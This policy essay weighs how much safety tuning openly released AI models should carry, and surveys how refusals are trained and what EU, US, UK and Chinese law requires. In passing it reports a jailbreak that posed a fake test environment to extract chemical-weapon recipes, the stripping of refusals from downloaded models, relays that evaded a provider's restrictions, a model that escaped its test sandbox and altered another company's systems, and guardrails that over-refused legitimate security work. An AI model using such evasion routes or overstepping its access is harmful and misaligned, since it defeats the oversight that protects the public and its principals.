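# Should Openly Released AI Models Carry Only the Safety Tuning the Law Requires?

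## Open-weight models, safety tuning and the positions in dispute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Moonshot and Z.ai in China publish such models, as do OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in the United States. Before release, many publishers add some safety tuning, which is training that makes a model refuse certain requests or soften its answers to them. People disagree about how much safety tuning a released model should have. Some argue that the publisher should train in only what the law requires and leave the rest to whoever runs the model. Others argue for more, because strangers may misuse the model and the publisher's reputation may suffer.

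In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. If these gaps hold, abilities that closed services now restrict will be available in downloadable models by the summer of 2027.

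### What a publisher releases

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. They can also train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

People often call such models open source, which overstates what they are getting. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because many "open" releases come without the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, also asks for the data recipe. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable open releases and found none that supplied it, according to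 Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The missing data matters little to the dispute about safety tuning, because having the weights is enough to change what a model refuses.

The more important contrast is with closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines these as models whose parameters are private and which people can reach only through interfaces the developer controls. A user of a closed model sends a message to the company's servers and gets a reply, while a user of an open-weight model can keep the whole exchange on their own premises. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists the benefits to users as privacy, lower cost, freedom to customise, and a foundation that no provider can change or shut down.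 The last benefit is also the main worry, because a provider that can't shut a model down can't stop its misuse either. The institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

### How a model comes to refuse requests

In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network trillions of fragments of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gives slightly more probability to the fragment that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given the question "How does a pin-tumbler lock work?", it may answer, or it may add five more questions because the line looks like the start of a quiz. Even so, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

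The developer turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, each of which pairs a request with a reply worth imitating. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

Safety tuning uses the same methods. The examples pair requests the publisher does not want answered with a refusal or a careful partial answer for the model to imitate, and the refusal ranks higher in the comparisons. Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard told CBS News, for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that most models, open and closed, go through some of this tuning, and that the topics usually include racism, weapons and drugs.

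A model trained on examples of requests to refuse may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them, which critics call over-refusal. Safety tuning also leaves the underlying knowledge largely intact. A model that refuses to describe a poison usually still contains the information, so further training can bring the answer back. Publishers can intervene earlier by removing texts on subjects such as dangerous biology from the base model's training data, which changes the model's knowledge more than its behavior. Casper and colleagues read current research as suggesting that filtering works durably for whole scientific domains but poorly for simple propensities such as refusing harmful requests.

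Even a publisher who wants no refusals has to train the model to act as an assistant, and that training is not completely separate from training it to refuse. For instance, a model trained on example answers copied from another company's assistant may also learn that assistant's refusals.

### One request by two routes

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects cases in which people tried to use Claude, the company's closed model, maliciously. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one that shows the extent of the safeguards around a model on a hosted service. In May 2026, a user asked Claude to prepare a grant application for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger traits. The proposed work would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade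 the immune system better.

A filter stopped the request. Anthropic calls its filters safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for forbidden requests and outputs. The next step depends on the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from Anthropic, explains that when a request to Claude Fable 5 is blocked, the service re-routes it to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. If the filter had missed the request, Claude's own safety tuning would have been the next obstacle.

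Through monitoring, Anthropic's investigators then linked the project to a military research institute, although the application had described the researchers as civilians. The request had arrived through an intermediary platform that bypassed the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and used what it had learned to update its safeguards for every later user. A company that hosts its model can also withdraw it. When outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.

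These measures can be evaded. The operator in the chikungunya case returned under new identities, and the intermediary platform sent prompts that Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. It is also unclear whether anyone meant harm. Such research can help with vaccines, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying it cannot "assert that they intended harm," referring to the scientists in its biological cases. Still, Anthropic had several chances to intervene, and it learned something each time.

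Suppose that the same applicant downloads an open-weight model and types the same request into a machine in the laboratory. The publisher may ship a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues describe such tools as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The publisher cannot monitor the prompt, because it never reaches a company's servers, and there is no account to ban. The publisher can release a corrected version, but the applicant can keep running the old one. Nor can the publisher recall the model. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it has no such power over gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

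Of these safeguards, only the safety tuning comes with the file, because it is in the weights, so the argument about how a released model should behave is mostly about tuning. Users can remove the tuning too, with some work, or download a copy from which someone else has already removed it.

Many people who use open-weight models do so in a way that falls between these two. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla gives for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware reports. Hardly anyone has that hardware at home, so most users must reach the model through a company that runs the weights for them and can restore filters, monitoring and bans if it chooses. Smaller models can be run without such a company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier's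 performance within a year.

### The five parties

A closed service involves a company, its customers and sometimes a reseller. Open weights involve more parties. The publisher trains the model and releases the weights. A modifier alters those weights and passes the result on, whether to make the model better at reading medical notes or to remove its refusals. A search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for models with their refusals removed, returns more than 8,000. A host stores weights for others to download, as Hugging Face does, or runs them on its own machines for paying customers. A deployer builds the model into a product or service. The user makes the request and acts on the answer.

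One organisation can fill several of these roles. A publisher that sells access to its own open-weight model is also a host. A company that runs a downloaded model for its own staff is a deployer. It takes on the security, software updates and compliance that a closed vendor would have handled, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which draws on Mozilla's research. Someone who retrains a model at home without sharing it is a user and not a modifier.

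Özcan and colleagues use broader categories, grouping developers, funders and distribution platforms as "builders and enablers". That grouping may be adequate for policy recommendations, but it is too broad for deciding who ought to prevent a given harm, because a publisher and a host can do quite different things about it. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across national borders, and that this makes it harder to determine who is accountable when something goes wrong.

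### The four positions

Let L be the set of requests that the law obliges a publisher to make its model refuse. Let S be a severe-harm list, a short list of dangers, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, that the publisher picks out whether or not the law mentions them. Let P be everything that the publisher's own usage policy forbids. The positions differ in which refusals they would have a publisher train in:

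- No safety tuning: none.
- The legal minimum: L.
- The legal minimum plus a severe-harm list: L ∪ S.
- The publisher's full usage policy: L ∪ S ∪ P.

Each position includes all the refusals of the one before it. Most usage policies already forbid what is illegal or catastrophic, so in the last case the union adds little. Some laws may require a softened answer or a warning rather than a refusal, and L should cover those duties too.

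L covers only the requests that the law requires a publisher to train a model to refuse, which is a much smaller set than all requests connected to something illegal. A burglar who reads about locks and then breaks into a house has committed a crime, but that does not mean the law requires publishers to train models to withhold information about locks. L also varies from country to country, while model files can be downloaded across borders. Anyone defending "the legal minimum" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the law of the publisher's home country, the law of each market, or the strictest law anywhere.

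How far apart the positions are also depends on the law. The first two coincide where L is empty, and the second and third coincide where L already contains everything on the severe-harm list. Two people could therefore disagree in principle about severe harms and still recommend the same model in a country with strict enough laws.

All four positions concern only the weights. Someone can defend the legal minimum for a released model and still want every product built on it to include a guard model, a separate model that checks requests and answers against a written policy. Under the fourth position, the publisher must train its policy into the weights, and printing it in the licence is not enough. According to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military uses.

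Publishers differ in practice, though the evidence is patchy. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This fits either of the first two positions, but it seems to rule out a severe-harm list that covers biology with any breadth. It doesn't show how GLM-5.2 responds to other requests, such as one to encourage self-harm. Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 evidently refused some requests, because Mindgard had to trick it into responding as if it were in a secure test environment before it would give recipes for chemical weapons.

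### Whether to allow open weights at all

The dispute over banning open weights is separate, although the same people often take part in both. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies (by CBS News' count), including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

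Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents the case for open weights as one of ownership, since only a downloaded model truly belongs to the user, while a hosted one comes on the company's terms. The case against is that nobody can deny criminals access. The essay's author stays neutral and expects governments to act after the first serious incident either way.

A position on whether models should be released does not settle how they should be tuned. The essay accepts that anyone can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack. Some people infer that governments should forbid the release. Others could infer that refusals are wasted effort and that the publisher may as well leave them out. A firm opponent of any ban can also consistently want the full usage policy trained into every release. Özcan and colleagues come closest to linking the two questions,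 since they would let publishers open a model only after a demonstration that it is safe enough. Under such a rule, a model with little safety tuning might not qualify for release, but the publisher would still have to decide which requests the model should refuse.

### Seven test requests

The table below applies the four positions to seven requests. It assumes a severe-harm list that covers only mass-casualty weapons and a cautious usage policy like one a large commercial service might write. "Depends on the country" marks entries where L, and so the answer, changes with the jurisdiction.

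| Request | No safety tuning | Legal minimum | Legal minimum plus severe-harm list | Full usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A murderer's monologue for a novel | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| How locks are picked | Answers | Answers | Answers | Depends on the policy |
| Analysis of a malware sample | Answers | Answers | Answers | Depends on the policy |
| A sexual image of a real person | Answers | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Refuses |
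| Encouragement of self-harm | Answers | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Refuses |
| Criticism of a government | Answers | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| Help enhancing a pathogen | Answers | Depends on the country | Refuses | Refuses |

All four positions would count it as a mistake for a model to refuse the novelist, so the complaint is mainly about bad training. It does count somewhat against the positions that favor more refusals, because each refusal a publisher trains into a model adds another example that an innocent request might resemble.

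Whether a model should discuss lock-picking depends largely on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Hobbyists have long published on the subject, so the added harm is presumably small, and a policy that forbids the topic prevents very little of it.

Restricting help with malware is difficult because attackers and defenders ask for the same thing. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with advanced closed models, but the guardrails on Claude Opus and Claude Fable wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit. Hugging Face then used open-weight models for the investigation. The incident shows how a broad policy can obstruct a user with a good reason to ask. But it is only one case, and it does not show that tuning was responsible, because hosted services combine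 tuning with filters.

The sexual image, which would be requested from an image generator, and the encouragement of self-harm each hurt one particular person, so a list confined to mass casualties covers neither. Where no law covers them, only the full usage policy stops them. A defender of the severe-harm list could add both, but would then need a definition of "severe" that includes them and still keeps the list short. Self-harm poses another problem, because a model can encourage it through a general eagerness to please. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had this fault, and a publisher cannot fix it by training a model to refuse one kind of request.

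The legal minimum is not always permissive, as requests for criticism of a government show. Özcan and colleagues name content control among the main concerns of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Where a law of that kind obliges a publisher to suppress political criticism, L includes requests for it. The two stricter positions also refuse these requests, because they only add refusals to L. A publisher who objects to such a law has to break it, stay out of the country, or release a separate version there.

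The severe-harm list adds something of its own only in the pathogen row, and even there someone has to decide what it covers. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu, some of which were relevant to airborne transmission between mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, and the weaker ones helped mostly with data analysis and study design, which the company considered limited help. A publisher who puts "enhancing a pathogen" on the list still has to decide whether it covers a statistics question from that researcher.

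## What the law requires of an openly released model

Under the legal minimum, a publisher trains in only the refusals in L. Most AI law has little to do with refusals. Some laws ban a kind of system or output, such as a tool for making sexual images of children. Others require the publisher to assess a model's dangers, document its development and report accidents, which the publisher can often do without changing how the model behaves. If a law required only disclosure, a publisher could comply by stating accurately that its model will explain anything to anyone.

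A law adds a request to L only if it applies to whoever releases the weights and can be satisfied only by training the model to refuse. A ban may instead bind only the user, or the company that builds a product on the model. Even a ban that binds the publisher may allow other ways to comply, such as removing certain images from the training data. As of December 2026, hardly any AI law in the European Union, the United States, Britain or China clearly meets both conditions, though a European ban that took effect on 2 December comes close.

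### European duties on general-purpose models

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under European Commission guidance, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. This threshold is low. Training a model with about one billion parameters typically takes about that much computation, and almost every open-weight model under debate exceeds it. The guidance does not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

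The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market, so an American or Chinese publisher becomes a provider once Europeans can download its model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. It also needs a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, if based outside the EU, a representative inside it. These duties do not affect which requests the model refuses.

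Publishers of open-source models do not have to keep the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory. A publisher who offers the weights for download but charges companies to use them would presumably not qualify for this exemption.

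The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, which roughly means one that matches the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller ones. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is weaker than the presumption implies. Unless that argument succeeds, it must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, though this last duty makes little sense for weights that the publisher is giving away. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the systemic risks, which include chemical, biological and nuclear disasters, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of basic rights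 and AI that escapes human control.

Of these duties, only the duty to mitigate might require a model to refuse requests. The Act does not say how to mitigate, and a provider can either follow the official Code of Practice or show that other means are adequate. The Code's safety chapter, from July 2025, lists examples including filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning the model to refuse. It also calls for mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. A publisher of open weights has fewer methods to choose from, because input and output filters and monitoring work only where someone keeps them switched on. To reduce the biological risk of a very large open model, the publisher has to filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or do both.

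In Europe, the legal minimum is close to the severe-harm list only for the largest models, for which the law already covers mass-casualty weapons. Two models could give identical help with a pathogen, and only the provider of the one above the training threshold would have to do anything about it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office initially relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail. Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop a publisher from offering open weights, but it would not delete the copies people already have.

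### The European ban on systems that make sexual images

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly simplifies and postpones parts of the AI Act. It also adds two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico, the first ban followed international outrage after the chatbot Grok briefly let users of X create sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister.

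A provider breaks the ban if it puts on the market a system intended to make such material, such as a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs. It also breaks the ban if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification," and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures." This second case matters more to publishers of general image models. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads it as extending the ban beyond purpose-built apps to providers of general-purpose generators that lack reasonable safeguards.

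A model's ability to produce the material does not by itself put its provider in breach, as the law firm William Fry points out in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A provider with adequate safeguards complies even if someone occasionally gets round them. Under Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently less likely. The recital lists refusal training as one of several possible measures, which is probably as close as European law comes to prescribing safety tuning by name.

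Yet most of the other measures on that list are of limited use to a publisher of weights. Abuse detection and a procedure for acting on complaints require a running service. Users can leave out an output filter that ships with the model. The licence can restrict use, though William Fry thinks a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to prove that its safeguards were adequate. The remaining measures are cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. An image generator that has seen no nudity may be unable to produce a convincing nude, so it would not need to refuse. Even this ban therefore does not strictly add a request to L, although the publisher of an image model has few ways to comply without changing the weights.

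How much the publisher has to do depends on the phrase "significant technical modification." If removing a model's refusals with a ready-made script counts as significant, the publisher answers only for the model as released, and ordinary refusal training may be enough. If it does not count, the publisher may need safeguards that survive the script. Recital 12 does not settle this, but it says that corrections after reported misuse should be reasonable for the particular system, taking into account its distribution strategy, and it gives open-source releases as an example. That suggests some leniency towards publishers who cannot update other people's copies, at least after the misuse has happened.

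Language models that write only text also fall outside the ban's main subject, however explicit the text. The ban covers images, video, audio "or similar material," and the directive that supplies its definition of child abuse material covers visual depictions and live performances.

The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Enforcement in the member states looks weaker. UA.News reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not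 yet appointed the regulators the Act requires. A publisher committed to the legal minimum therefore has to decide whether to follow the law as written or as enforced. The position makes sense only if it refers to the law as written, because otherwise it would mean less safety tuning wherever a regulator was slow.

### Whether a file of weights is a system

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems from models. The bans in Article 5 apply to systems, while the documentation and risk duties apply to models. Recital 97 says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. On this reading, a publisher who uploads only the weights and a description of the architecture has released a model, and the ban on sexual-image systems does not apply. The Commission seems to have reasoned similarly about Article 50, which requires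 chatbots to disclose that they are AI and generators to mark their output. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the final guidelines on Article 50 distinguish open-source systems, which the article covers, from open-source components such as models.

The ban's wording gives some support for applying it to a model released without an interface, but less than it first seems to. The second branch refers to a system's training and architecture, and the recital mentions both refusal training and open-source releases. Legislators would have had less reason to mention these if a publisher could avoid the ban by leaving out the interface. But people also release complete image programs as open source, with weights and interface together, and the wording makes sense if it refers to them. An open-source licence does not exempt these programs from the ban, because the Act's general exemption for open-source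 systems does not extend to Article 5.

Few publishers upload only the weights. Many add code for running the model, and some put a demonstration on the same page, where visitors can type a request and see an image. The demonstration is a system by any definition, and the publisher is its provider. The weights alone are probably not a system, in which case the duty passes to whichever host or deployer adds the missing parts. On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may clarify what counts as a system, but only a court can settle it. Until then, a publisher who releases an image model and assumes it is not a system risks a very large fine.

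The AI Act requires no safety tuning for a text-only model below the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that applied only the safety tuning the Act requires would therefore release such a model with none.

### State and federal law in the United States

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers, and generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.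 Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

These are duties to assess, document and report. None of them specifies requests that a model must refuse. They fall mainly on large companies, so a small laboratory could publish a strong model without being subject to most of them. A large company cannot avoid them by releasing the weights, at least in California, where the statute's definition of deployment includes giving a model to others to modify or copy.

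SB 53 can nevertheless turn a voluntary refusal into a legal duty, because a large developer must comply with the framework it has published. Suppose a publisher promises in its framework that its open models will refuse to help with biological weapons. If it then releases a model without that refusal, it breaks the law, even though the statute doesn't mention the refusal. The publisher can amend the framework first, but it must publish and justify the change. A competitor whose framework relies on filtering the training data has no such duty. L can therefore differ between two publishers in the same state, and a publisher that wants to keep L small has a reason to promise little.

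No federal statute requires safeguards in a model's weights. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It does not regulate the models that generate such images.

The federal government also runs a voluntary safety review for AI models. Little about it is public, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that it apparently excludes open weights. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that does not cooperate might face export controls or some other intervention. He thinks open weights were excluded partly because a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models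 overshot its goal.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, the company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously because its weights would be open. This is a good argument for reviewing both models, but it does not establish a duty to train in refusals, since the government could examine an open model thoroughly and still let the publisher release it with no safety tuning. MacCarthy would go further than review by requiring risk reduction and banning models that fail, but in August 2026 he was still urging Congress to pass such a law.

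### British and Chinese rules

British criminal law regulates image generators mainly by their purpose. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on new offences covering tools that create fake intimate images. In its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the government proposed a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill defined a generator as something "made or adapted" for creating such images or helping to create them.

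A modifier who retrains an image model to produce abuse material fits that definition exactly. The original model's publisher apparently does not, even if the misuse was easy to foresee, because the publisher made the model for other purposes. Unlike the European rule, the definition does not cover foreseeable output, so it does not require publishers of general-purpose models to train them to refuse such requests. The EU may soon also have a criminal law like Britain's. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, the international network of child-protection hotlines, describes a revised directive covering AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child abuse material. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June 2026, but the directive still had to be formally adopted.

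China regulates what models may generate far more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. They also forbid discrimination, violence, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and fix the problem, for instance by training the model further.

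In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document that turns this into a refusal test. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to specifying L, and it also treats over-refusal as a defect.

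China's Interim Measures apply to those who offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Publishing model weights for others to run is not clearly such a service. A Chinese publisher might therefore have to build political refusals into its chatbot but not into the weights it releases.

### Whose law sets the minimum

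"The legal minimum" could mean the refusals that the publisher's home country requires, all the refusals required by at least one country where the publisher offers the model, or all those required by at least one country anywhere. People usually mean the last of these when they talk about following the strictest law, though no single law is strictest. One country may be strict about sexual images and another about politics, and a publisher who wanted to satisfy both would have to combine their requirements.

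Following only home-country law is simple, and the publisher can know in advance what it requires. But the publisher could still break the law elsewhere, since the AI Act applies to foreign providers whose models reach the European market. This approach would also reward a publisher for moving to the most permissive country. The combined requirements of every market where the model is offered better describe the publisher's actual obligations, but a file on a public site is available almost everywhere. Unless the publisher blocks downloads from some countries, this can come close to meeting every country's requirements. Blocking might help legally even though copies would still cross borders. Reed Smith notes that, under the Article 50 guidelines, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself create duties for a foreign provider. Those guidelines concern transparency, and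 the same reasoning may not apply to the bans.

A publisher cannot train a model to apply the law of the place where each user lives, because the model cannot reliably detect where it is running, and the user may be offline. Only someone who runs the model for known customers can adjust its behavior to those customers' local law.

The differences appear in three of the seven test requests. The table applies to an American publisher whose large model produces text and images, exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold and is available in Europe. The last column adds the law of a country that requires publishers to suppress political criticism.

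| Request | American law only | American, EU and British law | With a censoring country's law added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a real person | No refusal required | Safeguards required if the release is a system; refusal is one option | At least the same |
| Criticism of a government | No refusal required | No refusal required | Refusal required |
| Help enhancing a pathogen | No refusal required, unless the publisher's own framework promises one | Mitigation required; refusal is one option | At least the same |

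The European ban on certain sexual images shows that even a narrow legal duty can cause over-refusal. The ban exempts images made with the person's consent, images of people who do not exist, and cartoonish images. A downloaded model cannot check consent, and it often cannot tell a real face from an invented one. A publisher might therefore train it to refuse every realistic nude, including an artist's request for a figure study of an imaginary person. The regulation permits that picture, so a refusal added to comply with the law would go beyond it. Recital 12 describes a better arrangement for systems intended to make intimate images, in which the method of distribution allows the provider to collect and prove consent. A provider could do this through a website, but not by releasing a file that anyone can copy.

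Someone using a model at home may have no duties under the AI Act, because it excludes individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. William Fry concludes that national criminal law mostly governs what these users do. European law already places part of the duty on providers, even if a publisher believes that the user, as the wrongdoer, should bear all of it.

In the pathogen case, European law is vague. It requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to mitigate biological risk but doesn't specify which questions that covers, so the publisher has to decide that itself, as it would with a severe-harm list. This weakens one attraction of the legal minimum, that it seems to spare publishers from making moral judgements about their users' requests. Publishers can defer to the law only where it is specific, and on mass-casualty weapons it requires them to use their own judgement.

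### When the law demands political refusals

The third request, for criticism of a government, is the hardest case for anyone who treats legality as the only standard. If a country's censorship law requires a model to refuse such requests, people who download that model in countries where the criticism is lawful get the same refusals. A defender could reply that the position only describes what a publisher can be made to do, and that the fault lies with the law. That reply is fair, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that following the law produces a permissive model. Someone who supports the legal minimum because users should decide for themselves has a reason to oppose these refusals even where the law requires them.

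The Chinese rules apply to services, so the conflict arises less often than it first appears. A publisher could comply by adding political refusals through a filter on its Chinese chatbot and leaving them out of the weights. But it may have practical reasons to train them in anyway. Using one model everywhere is cheaper than maintaining two, and a model that already passes the Chinese tests is easier to sell at home. Under the TC260 document, companies that build services on someone else's model were also supposed to use one that the authorities had registered. A publisher that trains in political refusals for reasons like these exceeds the legal minimum, as an American company does when it trains in its own usage policy.

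Users abroad can sometimes undo the result. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the new weights as R1 1776. The retraining took engineers and money, and most users run the model as the publisher trained it.

If a publisher stays out of the censoring country, the union over markets excludes that country's law, so L no longer includes the political refusals. An American company with no business there can do this, but a company with its headquarters and staff in the country cannot, because its home law applies to it on every reading.

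### When the law changes

The law can change after a model's weights are released. For example, the EU's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gives providers of models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. This is reasonable for documentation and copyright policies, which a company can still write for an old model. It is less clear what mitigation could mean for a systemic-risk model that people downloaded in 2024, because the publisher cannot retrain their copies.

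It is also unclear whether the new bans cover systems released before they took effect. The bans forbid placing certain systems on the market, which the European Commission's guidance on models defines as making them available in the EU for the first time. If the same definition applies here, a complete image program that Europeans could first download in 2023 was on the market before the ban. One could argue that its provider therefore has nothing left to violate, or that continuing to offer the program defeats the purpose of the law. For machine-readable marking, the Omnibus explicitly addresses old systems and gives their providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under either reading of the bans, a company that now uses the old program to make the forbidden material breaks the separate ban on use.

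Perhaps the most workable version of the legal minimum is the law on the day of release, with a promise to update later versions. A publisher can follow that rule, and nobody could reasonably blame it for failing to predict legislation. "Only what the law requires" then describes a particular version on a particular date. For example, the New York and Illinois laws will not yet be in effect if a large American developer releases a model in December 2026, but they will be if it waits until January. A publisher that knows which laws are coming could tune for them early, but would then be doing more than the current law requires. People who want more safety tuning can also argue that laws tend to arrive after the danger.

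Laws also become looser. The same Omnibus that added the bans postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If a country repealed a duty to suppress political criticism, every copy trained under the old law would still refuse to write such criticism until someone retrained it. The European digital-rights network EDRi gives another reason not to treat current law as a settled judgement. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that legislators rushed the new bans through the wrong procedure, although the Act already had a proper one for updating its list of prohibited practices. It also objects that companies in the EU can still export systems that the Act prohibits there. An EU publisher could thus release to users abroad an image generator that is illegal at home and still claim to meet the Act's minimum requirements.

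## The argument that lawful use should be left to the user

The main case for the legal minimum starts from the freedom of the person who runs the model. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adults may seek lawful information and make lawful things.
2. A model on someone's own machine is that person's own tool.
3. A private company has no mandate to narrow what people may lawfully do.
4. Law is the only standard that a diverse public has agreed on.
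5. Therefore a publisher should train in no more safety tuning than the law requires.

There is a gap between Premise 1 and the conclusion. Premise 1 means that nobody may stop adults from asking, not that anyone has to help them. A bookseller who refuses to stock a manual on lock-picking leaves the customer's right to read it intact. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to show that a publisher who trains a model to refuse is interfering with users, not merely declining to help them. Premises 2 and 3 support this claim. If the refusal is built into something the user owns, by a company with no authority over the user, it looks more like interference than like a bookseller's decision not to stock a book.

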